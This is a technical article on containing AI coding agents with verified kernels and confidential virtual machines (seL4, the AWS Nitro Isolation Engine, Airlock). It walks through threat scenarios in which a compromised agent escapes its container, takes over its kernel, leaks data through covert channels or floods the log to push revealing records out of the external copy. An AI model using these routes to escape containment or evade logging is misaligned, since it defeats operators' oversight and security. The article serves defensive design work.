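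The result transfers only partly to AI agents. The helicopter ran a fixed set of programs, and its designers could decide in advance which compartments needed to communicate. A server for agents creates and deletes guests all day, and each new task may need different files and network access. UNSW is developing a system called Carrels that starts and stops isolated applications on seL4, but it is still a prototype.

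The attackers were also people, and they had six weeks. That is long for a penetration test, but an agent can run many attempts in parallel, and Dinaburg's agent found unknown flaws in far less time. The cache fault that seL4's developers fixed in 2026 had been in every earlier version, so years of use and testing had not revealed it. In 2021, DARPA repeated the challenge in public at the DEF CON hacking conference, where visitors could try to take over a drone running seL4. Heiser reports that nobody succeeded, but this too was a short contest between people and a system that did not change.

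### A verified kernel under an unverified guest

seL4's proof is still useful when the agent runs in Linux, because the verified kernel limits how far an attacker can go after compromising the guest. The agent needs compilers, package managers and a lot of other unverified software, and it can attack the Linux kernel inside its guest as easily on seL4 as on any other host. The camera compartment was in the same position.

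If the software company ran its coding agent this way, an agent that took over its guest's kernel would control the source code and everything else in that guest. It might then take over the guest's monitor, an unprivileged program dedicated to that guest. The next barrier would be seL4, whereas on Firecracker it would be the host's Linux kernel.

The repository token would be safe if a supervisor in another compartment held it. A log in a third compartment would survive as long as the agent could only add to it. The source code would have no such protection, because the agent has to read it to do its work.

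seL4 also does nothing by itself to protect a customer from the owner of the server, who can replace the kernel or read the memory. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC are working on this by running seL4 inside a confidential virtual machine, in place of Linux. The processor would keep the host out, and seL4 would keep the compartments inside the enclave apart, so an agent that captured its own compartment would not automatically control the whole enclave. They planned to show it starting on AMD's SEV-SNP in September 2026, while support for attestation was still in development. Those processors are x86, for which seL4's integrity and confidentiality proofs do not yet exist.

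## The Nitro Isolation Engine: taking trust away from the hypervisor

AWS now runs its own verified separation kernel on commercial servers with Graviton5, its newest Arm processor. The kernel, called the Nitro Isolation Engine, is a small program that keeps virtual machines apart. AWS announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026, with the first Graviton5 machines. It is always on. AWS kept its existing hypervisor but removed its direct access to the virtual machines, so an attacker who takes over the hypervisor should still be unable to read them.

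### What the hypervisor lost

AWS rents virtual machines to customers through a service called EC2, which has used hardware and software called the Nitro System since 2017. Dedicated circuit boards, the Nitro Cards, handle networking, storage and management. The Nitro hypervisor divides the main processor and its memory among the virtual machines. According to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), the hypervisor has no command line or remote login, and AWS employees cannot read a customer's memory.

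On earlier servers, this promise depends on the whole hypervisor. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a threat model for the enclaves that EC2 customers can create, had to assume that the hypervisor behaves correctly and is not malicious, which nobody could prove. Besides the isolation code, the hypervisor contains device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and its developers did not design it for verification. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives this as the reason for moving the isolation code into a separate component.

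The split follows Rushby's idea of separating policy from mechanism. The hypervisor still sets policy: which guests to create, how much memory each gets, when each one runs and when to move one to another server. The engine only enforces isolation, and it runs beneath the hypervisor with more privilege. The hypervisor must go through the engine for any operation that touches a guest's memory, registers or devices, and the engine is the only component that mediates access to customer data, according to Saidi in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*.

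### Giving memory to a new guest

*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that the engine enforces isolation mainly by controlling the second-stage translation tables. When a program in a guest reads an address, the processor translates it twice. The first set of tables, maintained by the guest's kernel, converts the program's address into what the guest treats as a physical address. The second set converts that into a real location in the server's memory. If the second-stage tables have no entry leading to a location, the guest cannot reach it, whatever its kernel does to the first set.

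Suppose AWS starts a virtual machine for the software company's coding agent. The hypervisor chooses some free memory and makes a hypercall (a request to the more privileged software beneath it) asking the engine to give that memory to the new guest. The engine checks the request and, to preserve isolation, must refuse it if the memory already belongs to another guest or to the engine itself. If the request is valid, the engine adds the memory to the guest's second-stage tables, and the hypervisor can no longer read that memory. After the company shuts the machine down, the engine erases the memory before another guest can use it, so the next customer cannot read the company's source code.

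A hostile hypervisor might try to assign the same memory to two guests to let one read the other's data. On an older server, it could have written the page-table entries itself. On Graviton5, it has to request the change from the Nitro Isolation Engine, which should reject it. AMD's SEV-SNP prevents this attack with a table of page owners that the processor enforces. AWS enforces the restriction in software, which is easier to fix than a chip.

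### Contracts and total correctness

AWS proved the engine correct with Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that seL4's developers also used. The engine is written in Rust, but the full language has too many features to reason about easily, so the team used a restricted subset called μRust ("micro Rust"). This subset leaves out advanced features such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses which version of a function to call while it runs. The team then defined the meaning of every μRust construct in Isabelle's logic.

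Each function has a contract, made up of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition describes the system before the function runs, and the postcondition describes it afterwards. For the memory request, a much simplified contract might have these two parts:

- **Precondition:** the block of memory is free and guest 7 exists.
- **Postcondition:** the block belongs to guest 7, and no other guest can reach it.

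Mathematicians write the contract as {*P*} *c* {*Q*}, where *P* is the precondition, *c* the code and *Q* the postcondition. AWS's contracts require total correctness, which means that whenever the system starts in a state satisfying *P*, the code finishes and leaves a state satisfying *Q*. Partial correctness, a weaker requirement, would allow the code to run forever. AWS's proof, unlike the one for xv6, rules this out within each call it covers. It also rules out crashes and memory errors, because code that crashes never reaches *Q*.

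The contract also has to guarantee that the rest of memory stays the same. Listing every other guest's memory in every contract would be hopeless, so the team writes contracts in separation logic. In this notation, *P* ∗ *R* means that *P* describes one part of memory and *R* describes another part that does not overlap with it. A standard rule then applies:

{*P*} *c* {*Q*} implies {*P* ∗ *R*} *c* {*Q* ∗ *R*}

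If *R* describes a neighbouring guest's memory, a proof about guest 7's request also shows that the neighbour's memory is unchanged, even though the neighbour does not appear in the contract.

To prove a contract, the team works backwards from the postcondition *Q*. They calculate the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition that guarantees the code finishes in a state satisfying *Q*, and then show that *P* implies it. For code that adds two numbers, this condition is that the sum fits in the space available.

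The engine cannot assume its callers are honest, so the contracts must also cover senseless requests. Amazon Science gives the example of a guest's virtual processor sending a request to turn itself on. It must already be on to send the request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error "AlreadyOn" and change nothing else. Even this contract is long, because the engine has to make several other checks first.

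The proof also covers the engine's "unsafe" code, which programmers have to mark as such because the Rust compiler cannot check it. An AWS talk, *re:Invent 2025*, states that the team proved this code sound. Firecracker's unsafe code has no comparable proof.

### Isolation between guests

The team also proved confidentiality and integrity, because correct contracts alone do not show that guests are isolated. They wrote a simpler specification in which each hypercall is a single step, and proved that the detailed contracts agree with it. The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference, the property that seL4's developers proved for their kernel. It makes an exception for permitted flows of information out of a guest. For example, the hypervisor may see a number that the agent's guest passes to it in a request. Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private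 state of every other unchanged.

Graviton5 has 192 processor cores, and several can call the engine at once. Treating each call as a single step is justified only if simultaneous calls cannot interfere with each other, which normally requires locks. Mulligan reports that the team proved the locks and similar code correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus. seL4's proofs assume a single core, so AWS has gone further on concurrency. But Amazon Science left its explanation of how the team reasons about concurrent code for later articles, so outsiders have less information for judging this part of the argument than the rest.

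The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 by June 2026. An ordinary laptop could check a quarter of a million lines in half an hour, according to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article about the proof assistant. Much of the total, according to the same article, describes the processor, the Rust code and the required security properties, and people still have to review those descriptions.

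### What the proof covers

AWS calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. The description is generous, because the proof so far covers only part of the engine and none of the larger hypervisor above it. In December 2025, Mulligan wrote that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations". Saidi's statement from June 2026 limits the proof to only the hypercalls that start, run and end a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues give the most exact list of what it covers in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk.

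| Part of the engine | State of the proof |
| --- | --- |
| Core calls for managing virtual machines | Proved |
| Guest power management, such as turning on a virtual processor | Proved |
| Various utility calls | Proved |
| Aborts, which occur when a guest attempts a memory access that the processor cannot complete | Partly proved |
| Management of PCI devices | Still to come |
| The virtual interrupt controller, which signals to a guest that something needs its attention | Still to come |

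The two missing parts matter for isolation. A PCI device that writes directly to memory could bypass the translation tables that the proof covers if the engine assigned it incorrectly. Guests use the virtual interrupt controller constantly, so a hostile guest has many chances to look for mistakes in it. Attackers have good reason to concentrate on such gaps, as seL4's recent flaws suggest.

The proof also depends on assumptions, which AWS details in a technical white paper. Saidi names two, that the Rust compiler works correctly and that the hardware does. For some processors, seL4's proofs do not need to assume a correct compiler. AWS's team has tested the real system against its specifications, using programs that Isabelle generated from them, but these tests cannot rule out every mismatch.

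AWS lists four properties: confidentiality and integrity, functional correctness, memory safety, and the absence of runtime errors. The list does not include protection against timing leaks. As with seL4, the word "confidentiality" could mislead a customer into thinking that it does.

### Who can check it

InfoQ (2026) reported in January that AWS would let customers review the engine's code and proofs. Five months later, Saidi still described third-party access as a plan. AWS has published AutoCorrode, the team's general tools for reasoning about Rust, so anyone can examine the definition of μRust and the proof method. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a tutorial at the programming languages conference PLDI, offered researchers hands-on work with examples from the project. None of this is an independent review of the engine. The security company NCC Group reviewed the Nitro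 System's design in 2023, before AWS announced the engine.

Anyone can download seL4 with its proofs and run the checker. Until AWS allows something similar, customers have to trust that its summaries describe the theorems accurately.

Even if AWS published everything, a customer still could not tell which program is running on a particular server. According to the re:Invent talk, AWS checks that each Graviton processor is a genuine part with the expected firmware, and can repeat the check throughout the server's life. But AWS performs that check itself, and it also designs the processor, the Nitro Cards, the hypervisor and the engine. A customer with a confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware at least gets a signature from a company other than the cloud provider. The engine is a strong defence against hypervisor bugs and other customers, but it adds much less for a customer whose main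 worry is AWS itself.

### SeKVM, an earlier split

Researchers at Columbia University had divided a hypervisor in much the same way in 2021. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* presents SeKVM, a modified version of KVM for Arm processors. KVM normally shares the kernel's full privileges with the rest of Linux. In SeKVM, a tiny core runs at the privilege level that Arm reserves for hypervisors, and the rest of the kernel runs one level below. The researchers verified only the core. Mulligan names SeKVM among the projects that inspired AWS's engine.

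SeKVM's core had to fit into a large existing system, whereas AWS designed a new component for verification from the start. AWS also controls the processor and the cards around it, and its hypervisor was already much smaller than Linux. Columbia's SeKVM is in some ways more useful to everyone else, because most companies that run sandboxes for agents use Linux and KVM.

Under SeKVM, PwnEscape, the flaw in the Linux kernel's network code that threatened Firecracker hosts, would be in the less privileged part of the kernel. An attacker could still crash the host and read fragments of that part's memory, including any unencrypted network traffic passing through it. But taking over that part would not give the attacker every guest's memory, because the core would still block access.

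### A compromised Nitro hypervisor

An attacker who exploits a bug to take control of the Nitro hypervisor on a Graviton5 server can stop the company's virtual machine, give it too little processor time, or refuse to start it. Total correctness does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that the engine finishes each request it receives, not that the hypervisor sends any.

The engine is the next barrier. The attacker can send it any sequence of hypercalls with any values, including ones that the real hypervisor would never send. The theorems cover all such sequences, provided they contain only proved calls. A careful attacker would therefore turn to device management, which the engine's developers wrote and tested to the same engineering standards but without a finished proof. Migration also deserves attention because it moves the contents of a guest's memory to another server, and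 neither Saidi nor Chong and colleagues name it among the proved operations.

If the attacker fails to break the engine, the company's source code and repository token stay private. The attacker can still see whatever the guest deliberately passes to the hypervisor, and presumably which guests are on the server and how busy they are. Because the hypervisor controls scheduling, the attacker can also choose which guest runs next and for how long, which helps them measure timing. The guest's network traffic and disk data pass through the Nitro Cards, which are separate hardware that the attacker does not yet control.

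The hypervisor's reports can't be trusted after such a break. AWS's records of administrative requests should remain intact, because those requests arrive from outside the server. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the Nitro Controller, which runs on one of the cards, as the only gateway between the server and the services that manage EC2. But a hypercall from the hypervisor to the engine never passes through that gateway. To notice an attacker probing the engine, AWS would need a log of refused requests, kept where the hypervisor could not alter it.

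Before the split, the same bug would have exposed every guest on the server.

### An agent that controls its guest's kernel

Now suppose the company's agent installs a malicious package, and the attacker behind it takes over the guest's kernel. The attacker then controls everything in the company's virtual machine, but the hypervisor and the engine are intact.

To reach another customer's data, the attacker has to get past the engine, either directly or by compromising the hypervisor first. Chong and colleagues' proof covers the guest's power requests and some of the memory faults it can cause. The virtual interrupt controller is the most obvious unproved part that the guest can reach. The attacker can also send malformed network and disk requests to the Nitro Cards, which must handle them safely. In a PwnEscape-style attack, the equivalent of the faulty Linux code would be on a card. A compromise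 there could expose other guests' traffic even if the engine worked perfectly.

None of this protects the company from its own agent. The engine isolates virtual machines from each other, but it does not control access to tokens or files or detect harmful changes to a repository, so the attacker can take the source code and use the repository token as easily as on any other server. If the company runs five agents in containers on one virtual machine, the engine treats them as a single guest, and the attacker can read all five.

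EC2 customers can also run part of their work in a Nitro enclave, an isolated virtual machine beside their main one. AWS says the same hypervisor technology isolates both enclaves and ordinary guests. An enclave could hold the supervisor, but putting the agent's tools in the same enclave would not isolate the two from each other. Trail of Bits advises treating the whole enclave as compromised if anything inside it is.

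Logs inside the guest are suspect, and AWS cannot inspect the guest's memory to reconstruct what happened, because it designed the system to prevent its staff from reading that memory. The company has to rely on network records and any logs it sent elsewhere before the attack.

### Whether Firecracker runs above the engine

Many agents on AWS run in Firecracker microVMs, but AWS's public documents do not state whether the engine runs beneath them. Wilson's slides mention Firecracker, and the Lambda and Fargate services that use it, as another product of the same approach to security, but do not connect it to the engine.

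The answer depends on how the operator sets up the host. An operator can rent a whole physical server, as Vercel does. AWS says customers can run their own hypervisor on such a server, or none. It offers a bare-metal version of R9g, a family of Graviton5 machines, and describes the engine as a feature of the whole family. AWS does not explain in its announcement what the engine does without a Nitro hypervisor above it. Even if the engine is active there, all the microVMs belong to the operator's single Linux host, and the server has no other EC2 customer for the engine to protect.

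The other possibility is nested virtualisation, which lets an operator run microVMs inside an ordinary EC2 virtual machine. EC2 gained this feature in early 2026, according to sitole's Hacker News post *AWS Adds support for nested virtualization*. On a Graviton5 server that offered it, the engine would separate the operator's virtual machine from other customers'. An agent that escaped from its microVM and took control of the Linux host could then read every other microVM on that host, but not the rest of the server.

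In both cases, only Linux and KVM separate one agent's microVM from the next. An operator who wants the engine to separate two agents has to give each its own EC2 machine. The smallest machine in the R9g family has one virtual processor and 8 gigabytes of memory, while Firecracker adds less than 5 megabytes to the memory a microVM's guest uses. Separate machines are reasonable for a few agents that handle valuable secrets, but unrealistic for a service that starts thousands of short tasks.

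## Airlock: putting the supervisor in a second confidential virtual machine

Unlike the Nitro Isolation Engine, a supervisor can control what a company's own agent does with files and tokens, as long as the agent cannot take over the supervisor. Airlock, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, runs the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines on one computer. All of the agent's network traffic and file access goes through the supervisor's machine, hidden from the host.

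### OpenShell and the place of the supervisor

The researchers adapted a supervisor from OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents under a fixed policy. Red Hat also used OpenShell in its test with Kata.

OpenShell has four parts. Users interact only with the gateway, where they create an agent, provide its policies and credentials, and send it tasks. For each agent, the gateway starts a supervisor, which decides on the agent's requests, opens network connections for it and adds the credentials. The agent runs in a sandbox together with the broker, a small unprivileged program that intercepts the agent's connection attempts and forwards them to the supervisor. The compute driver puts the sandbox and the supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers, and blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

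NVIDIA describes OpenShell as an early preview and promises that an agent cannot override its policies or leak credentials, "even if compromised". Whether that is true depends on where the supervisor runs. If it runs in a container beside the agent's, an agent that takes over the host's kernel also controls the supervisor. Putting both containers inside one confidential virtual machine would keep the host out, but the agent and the supervisor would still share a kernel, and an agent that took it over would get the policy, the credentials and the log. If each runs in its own confidential virtual machine, the supervisor shares a kernel with neither the agent nor the host.

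### Realms and the firmware that manages them

Airlock runs on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, where a confidential virtual machine is called a "realm". The Linux kernel documentation's *Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* explains that the processor divides the system into four worlds: Normal, Secure, Root and Realm. The host's operating system and hypervisor run in the Normal world. A small monitor in the Root world, the most privileged of the four, manages switching between them.

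The processor keeps the host out of realms by checking each memory access against a table that records which world owns each 4-kilobyte block. Only the monitor can change the table. This check does not keep one realm out of another, because all realms belong to the same world.

The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), firmware that runs with more privilege than the realms, separates them from each other by controlling the second-stage translation tables, much as AWS's engine does. The host's hypervisor still allocates memory to each realm and schedules it.

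The hardware only partly enforces the boundary between the agent's machine and the supervisor's, though *Airlock* describes it as hardware-enforced. *CAEC* (2025), earlier work by some of the same researchers, points out that isolation between realms depends entirely on checks that the RMM makes. The processor follows the translation tables as written, so a bug in the RMM that puts a wrong entry in them could give the agent access to the supervisor's memory.

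### Connecting two realms without the host

A realm normally sends its virtio requests to the host through memory that both can read. In Airlock, the agent's requests have to reach the supervisor's realm instead, and the host should not be able to read or change them. Arm's standard design does not allow two realms to share private memory, so Airlock requires modified firmware.

*CAEC* had already let two realms share a memory region that the host cannot access. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) then added policies in a system called MICA. Each realm gives the RMM a policy that lists the realms it may communicate with and specifies whether it may share memory with the host. The RMM opens a channel only if the two policies agree and each realm started with the software that the other's policy specifies. Nobody can change a policy once the RMM has accepted it, and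 the realm's attestation includes the policy. In Airlock, the policies let the agent's machine share memory only with the supervisor's machine.

The two machines also need to alert each other when a request is waiting. The host normally relays these signals, so it can see, delay or forge them. Airlock adds a function to the RMM that delivers signals directly from one realm to the other and rejects any forged by the host.

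Airlock builds two virtual devices on top of this channel, one for network connections and one for files. The agent's machine has no other network card or disk. Both devices keep the usual virtio request format, so agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run in the machine unmodified.

### One web request

Suppose the software company runs its coding agent on Airlock, and the agent has to send its change to the repository. The supervisor's machine holds the real repository token, and the agent has only a fake one that no service would accept.

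1. The agent asks its kernel to open a connection to the repository. A system-call filter catches the request, and the broker forwards it to the supervisor through the shared memory.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request against the company's network policy.
3. A logging service in the supervisor's machine records the connection and sends the record to a ledger outside the computer. If the connection uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, it has to wait until the ledger confirms the record.
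4. The supervisor opens the connection through a network card that its own machine controls.
5. The supervisor replaces the fake token with the real one and relays data between the agent and the repository.

The supervisor makes this replacement only in requests that the policy approves for that destination. A malicious package that sends the agent's token to a thief therefore sends only the fake one. The real token could still leak if the repository's server repeated it in a reply, since the supervisor relays replies to the agent. *Airlock* recommends credentials that are useless when copied, such as ones based on a private key that never leaves its owner.

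### One file write

Suppose the agent saves a source file. The broker has already used Landlock, a Linux feature, to restrict which file paths the agent can access. If those rules permit the write, the agent's kernel puts a request in the shared memory and signals the supervisor's machine. The kernel may collect several writes and send them together to save time.

A file server in the supervisor's machine receives the request and passes it to a policy engine. If the engine allows it, the server writes the data to a directory on its own disk and replies. It does not follow links that lead out of that directory, so a crafted file name cannot give the agent access to the supervisor's own files.

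The policy engine and Landlock apply the same rules from the user policy. This redundancy is useful because an agent that escapes its container or compromises its kernel may bypass Landlock but cannot switch off the engine.

The write does not wait for the external ledger. Recording every read and write separately would take too much time and storage, so the logging service summarises them in one record for each open file. It still records every creation, renaming and deletion individually.

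### The external log

The log contains the policies in force, decisions on file requests, connections the agent opened, and connections and name look-ups that left the supervisor's machine. It shows where the agent connected but not what it sent. Each record includes a cryptographic hash of the one before, so changing an old record breaks the chain after it.

By default, the logging service sends a batch of log entries every two seconds to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. When nothing is happening, the logging service still adds a record every ten seconds, so an investigator can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

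The log begins with the attestation of the supervisor's machine, which identifies the logging service's key, so outsiders can check the log. In an example from *Airlock*, a booking website could verify that a request came from an agent confined by genuine Airlock software under a known policy.

Each ledger entry holds at most 8 kilobytes. If a batch is larger, the entry contains a hash that covers all of its records, as many of the records as fit, and a count of those left out, which exist in full only in the supervisor's machine. A hostile agent could exploit this by creating and deleting many files, which would push the more revealing records out of the external copy. The hash would still expose any later change to the missing records, but the records could not be recovered from it.

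### When the agent leaves its container

Suppose a malicious package escapes from the agent's container but has not yet taken over the kernel. The attacker then controls one or more processes elsewhere in the agent's machine, and the broker's file rules may no longer apply to them.

This gains the attacker little outside that machine. The supervisor is still the only way to reach a website, and its policy engine checks file requests from the whole machine, not only from the container. The attacker can read the source code, as the agent could before the escape. The real token and the log are in the other machine, and the log remains accurate.

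### When the agent controls its kernel

An attacker who takes over the kernel controls everything in the agent's virtual machine. They can impersonate the broker, forge requests and write anything into the shared memory.

The supervisor's machine is designed for the case where an attacker has captured the agent's kernel, so it treats every request as hostile. It accepts no incoming connections from the agent's machine because its own software makes the first contact. The RMM prevents the captured kernel from opening a new channel to the host. To reach a site that the policy forbids, the attacker has to find a flaw in the supervisor's machine, the RMM or the host. The host is still slightly exposed because it emulates the configuration settings of the two virtual devices.

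The file policy is probably weaker than the network policy at this point. The policy engine applies different rules to different users of the agent's machine, but it relies on that machine's kernel to identify the user making each request, so a captured kernel can attribute the agent's request to the administrator. The user's own file policy covers only the sandbox's user, so the attacker would then face only the broader rules that Airlock loads at startup. Those rules still limit what the attacker can reach, but a company that wants to keep a file from a fully compromised agent should leave it out of the shared directory.

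The attacker still cannot read the repository token, but can get the supervisor to use it in any request that the policy approves. The log survives and shows what the agent's machine requested. Because the compromised kernel can misreport its users and processes, the log is poor evidence of which program made a request.

### When the host is hostile

An attacker who controls the host, perhaps after escaping from an unrelated guest, controls its hypervisor, its virtual machine monitors and the scheduling of both realms. The attacker can slow or stop the realms, but the processor and the RMM prevent access to the realms' private memory and the shared channel.

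Arm's design protects a realm's memory but not its disk. Unless the operator protects the disk separately, a hostile host may be able to read or alter the source code stored there, or replace the disk's contents with an older copy. The researchers tried adding ShieldFS, a file system that encrypts data and detects such replacement. Their test board has no hardware support for encryption, so ShieldFS slowed reads of large blocks from 112 to 14 megabytes per second, even without Airlock.

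A hostile host can also help a hostile agent. The host may have an internet connection that the supervisor does not control, so an agent that can pass data to the host could leak the source code. Airlock closes the obvious routes by ending memory sharing with the host and blocking direct calls to its hypervisor. But the agent could still encode data in the device settings that the host emulates, or in when it accesses them.

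The real token would not leak this way, because it was never in the agent's machine. Entries already in the external ledger are safe from the host, but they would not show the stolen source code, because it never passed through the supervisor.

### When the supervisor's machine falls

An attacker who captures the supervisor's machine defeats both Airlock's policy enforcement and its credential protection. They control the policy and can approve anything the agent asks for. They can also read the repository token and every other credential on the machine, and use them from another computer. The key for writing to the external ledger is among those credentials.

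The RMM still separates the attacker from the host and from other realms. The other barrier is the services that accept the stolen credentials, but those services help only if the company gave each token narrow permissions or can cancel it quickly.

The attacker can add false entries to the ledger but cannot change or remove old ones. Records of file access, name look-ups and unencrypted web requests from the last few seconds may be missing. Every new HTTPS connection the agent opened before the break is recorded, because none could open until the ledger had confirmed its record.

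Log entries written after the break are unreliable, even though they carry valid signatures. The log does not record when the attacker took over, so an investigator would have to work that out from other evidence.

### What the tests measured

No commercial processor with Arm's realms was available to the researchers. They checked that Airlock worked in QEMU, which can emulate realms, and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a cheap development board. The board's processor does not support realms, so modified software imitated them, and the results are estimates of Airlock's slowdown. The researchers support Airlock's security with a written analysis of the design. They did not have a red team attack it, as one attacked the seL4 helicopter.

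When the machines signalled each other directly, a signal and its reply took a median of 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 when the host relayed them.

Network connections between the machines carried 51% to 70% less data per second than connections between two programs in a single machine, though very short messages were slightly faster. Even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, was above the 2.5 gigabits per second the board's network card can handle, so the channel is unlikely to limit an agent's downloads.

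Most file operations lost no more than 14% of their speed. The exception was small writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue, which took 2.5 times as long.

To compare Airlock with ordinary OpenShell in a single confidential virtual machine, the researchers also ran 12 agent tasks, six times each, with the OpenClaw agent and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In the table, local time excludes waiting for the model and other remote services. The Airlock figures are without the external log.

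| Type of task | Total time, OpenShell | Total time, Airlock | Local time, OpenShell | Local time, Airlock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly disk | 66.7 s | 64.3 s | 15.3 s | 16.5 s |
| Mainly memory and computation | 86.0 s | 95.8 s | 14.7 s | 19.6 s |
| Mainly network | 104.3 s | 114.1 s | 16.5 s | 25.9 s |
| All 12 tasks | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |

The mean total time rose by only 7%, because waiting for the model takes up over 70% of it and Airlock did not lengthen that wait. The disk tasks finished sooner under Airlock, but the agent also happened to take fewer steps in those runs. Local time, a better measure of Airlock's own overhead, rose by 33%. The researchers did not check whether the agents completed the tasks correctly.

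With the external log switched on, the mean rose to 95.0 seconds. Each new HTTPS connection waited about a quarter of a second for the ledger, and a task opened about 15 connections.

Every agent also needs a second virtual machine, an overhead that running time doesn't measure. In the tests, the supervisor's machine used one of the three virtual processors and 1 of the 3 gigabytes of memory. Like a separate EC2 machine for each agent, this is affordable only for a few valuable agents.

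*Airlock* names NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as processors that could run the design. Mitchell (2026), in *Nvidia begins shipping Vera CPU for AI data centres*, reported the first deliveries of Vera in September. Nori (2026), in *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud*, described new Azure machines with Cobalt 200 in November. These machines would also need Airlock's own version of the RMM, which is part of the server's firmware, so a cloud provider would have to install it for its customers.

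### How much still has to work correctly

Airlock is designed to preserve enforcement and logs with a small trusted computing base. It removes the host's operating system and hypervisor from that base, along with everything in the agent's machine. The base still includes the processor, the monitor in the Root world, the modified RMM and the supervisor's entire machine.

The supervisor's machine contains a complete Linux kernel, OpenShell's gateway and supervisor, the programs that serve the two virtual devices, the policy engine and the logging service. The researchers added about 8,800 lines of their own code to it, mostly in Rust, and 629 lines of C to the RMM for signalling. Al Sadi and colleagues report that MICA, which Airlock builds on, increases the trusted computing base by 7%.

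PwnEscape shows why the Linux kernel matters here, because it reached the host's kernel through a guest's virtual network card. An agent on Airlock has no such card and can only ask for a connection. The supervisor's machine builds the packets, which closes that route.

But by default, the kernel in the supervisor's machine still handles the agent's side of each connection directly, so a hostile guest is again sending virtio requests to a Linux kernel written in C, where a mistake could expose the supervisor. Airlock also has a version that does this work in an ordinary Rust program, but the researchers preferred the kernel version because it was faster on their board. An operator more worried about escapes than speed might choose the Rust version, although it would still depend on the kernel beneath it.

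The best argument for Airlock is that the agent has fewer ways to attack the supervisor's Linux kernel than it would if the agent and supervisor shared one. Airlock's trusted base is small compared with a whole cloud host, but not compared with a kernel as small as seL4.

### What the proof of Arm's firmware covers

In *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (2022), Li, Li and colleagues at Columbia University and Arm proved an early version of the firmware correct before any processor could run it. The proof covers about 3,500 lines of the RMM and 800 lines of the Root-world monitor, but excludes some startup code and the cryptographic library that the RMM uses for attestation. It shows that realms keep their data confidential and intact even if the hypervisor is malicious. It does not cover side channels, physical attacks or a host that stops a realm.

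Li and colleagues proved that programs read the same data in the real system as in an imaginary one where every realm has its own physically separate memory and registers. If the host cannot see a secret in the imaginary system, it therefore cannot see it in the real one. The team could not use ordinary noninterference, the property that seL4's developers proved, because the host may take memory back from a realm without the realm's permission.

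Six rules define the exceptions, such as a realm deliberately writing to memory it shares with the host. To know what the theorem promises, a reader has to trust only the 200 or so lines that describe the imaginary system and these rules.

The work revealed several bugs in the prototype. One could have leaked a realm's data to the hypervisor through registers that the firmware did not clear. Another let the hypervisor change what a realm read from one of its own memory addresses. Arm's developers confirmed the bugs and used the findings to improve the firmware. The proofs are public, and VeriGu's guide to the code repository, *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, explains how to check them.

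The proof does not cover Airlock, because it depends on a fact that Airlock deliberately makes false. Write map<sub>*r*</sub>(*a*) = *h* if address *a* in realm *r* leads to the private memory block *h*. Li and colleagues proved that the firmware always preserves this condition:

map<sub>*r*</sub>(*a*) = *h* implies owner(*h*) = (*r*, *a*)

Each block has a single owner, so two realms can never share one. But in Airlock, the agent's realm *A* and the supervisor's realm *S* both need access to the blocks in their shared region. If *A* uses address *a* for a shared block *h* and *S* uses address *b*, then owner(*h*) would have to be both (*A*, *a*) and (*S*, *b*), which is impossible.

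This does not make the sharing unsafe. The shared region is limited, to 32 megabytes in the tests, and both realms must agree to it. But somebody would have to write a new condition, for example that a shared block has exactly two owners whose policies name each other, and prove that the modified firmware preserves it. The new signals between realms would also need a condition and a proof.

Arm has since checked newer versions of the firmware in other ways. Fox, Stockwell and colleagues (2023), in *A Verification Methodology for the Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture*, combined machine-checked proofs, automated analysis and testing to check the RMM's specification and a prototype. Vafeiadi Bila (2024) reports that Arm verified the specification with HOL4 and a C implementation with CBMC. *Verifying components of Arm Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) warns that a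 single tool can miss bugs, and reports that another tool found places where the code did not meet the specification.

All of this predates Airlock, which modifies the reference version of the firmware documented in Trusted Firmware's *Realm Management Monitor* (2026). Changes to verified code require new proofs. According to Columbia Engineering's *New computing architecture protects sensitive private data*, the 2022 team was working on ways to verify each firmware update quickly.

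Al Sadi and colleagues modelled MICA's policy language in Alloy, a formal modelling tool, and checked which realms could reach each other in different configurations. This can reveal mistakes in the rules, but it does not show that the RMM's C code follows them.

### VeriSMo and a possible version for AMD

VeriSMo, a verified program for AMD's SEV-SNP, is closer to a supervisor than the RMM is, because it runs inside a confidential virtual machine and protects itself from that machine's kernel. AMD provides four privilege levels within such a machine. VeriSMo runs at the highest, and Linux runs at a lower one and can call VeriSMo to protect keys, prevent changes to kernel code or measure software while the machine is running.

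Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) wrote the program in Rust and proved in *VeriSMo* that it works as specified, does not leak its secrets, and keeps the machine's memory confidential and intact even if the hypervisor is malicious. The whole proof takes about six minutes to check. It relies on the Rust compiler, the verification tool, a model of AMD's hardware and a small amount of trusted code, and does not cover physical attacks or denial of service.

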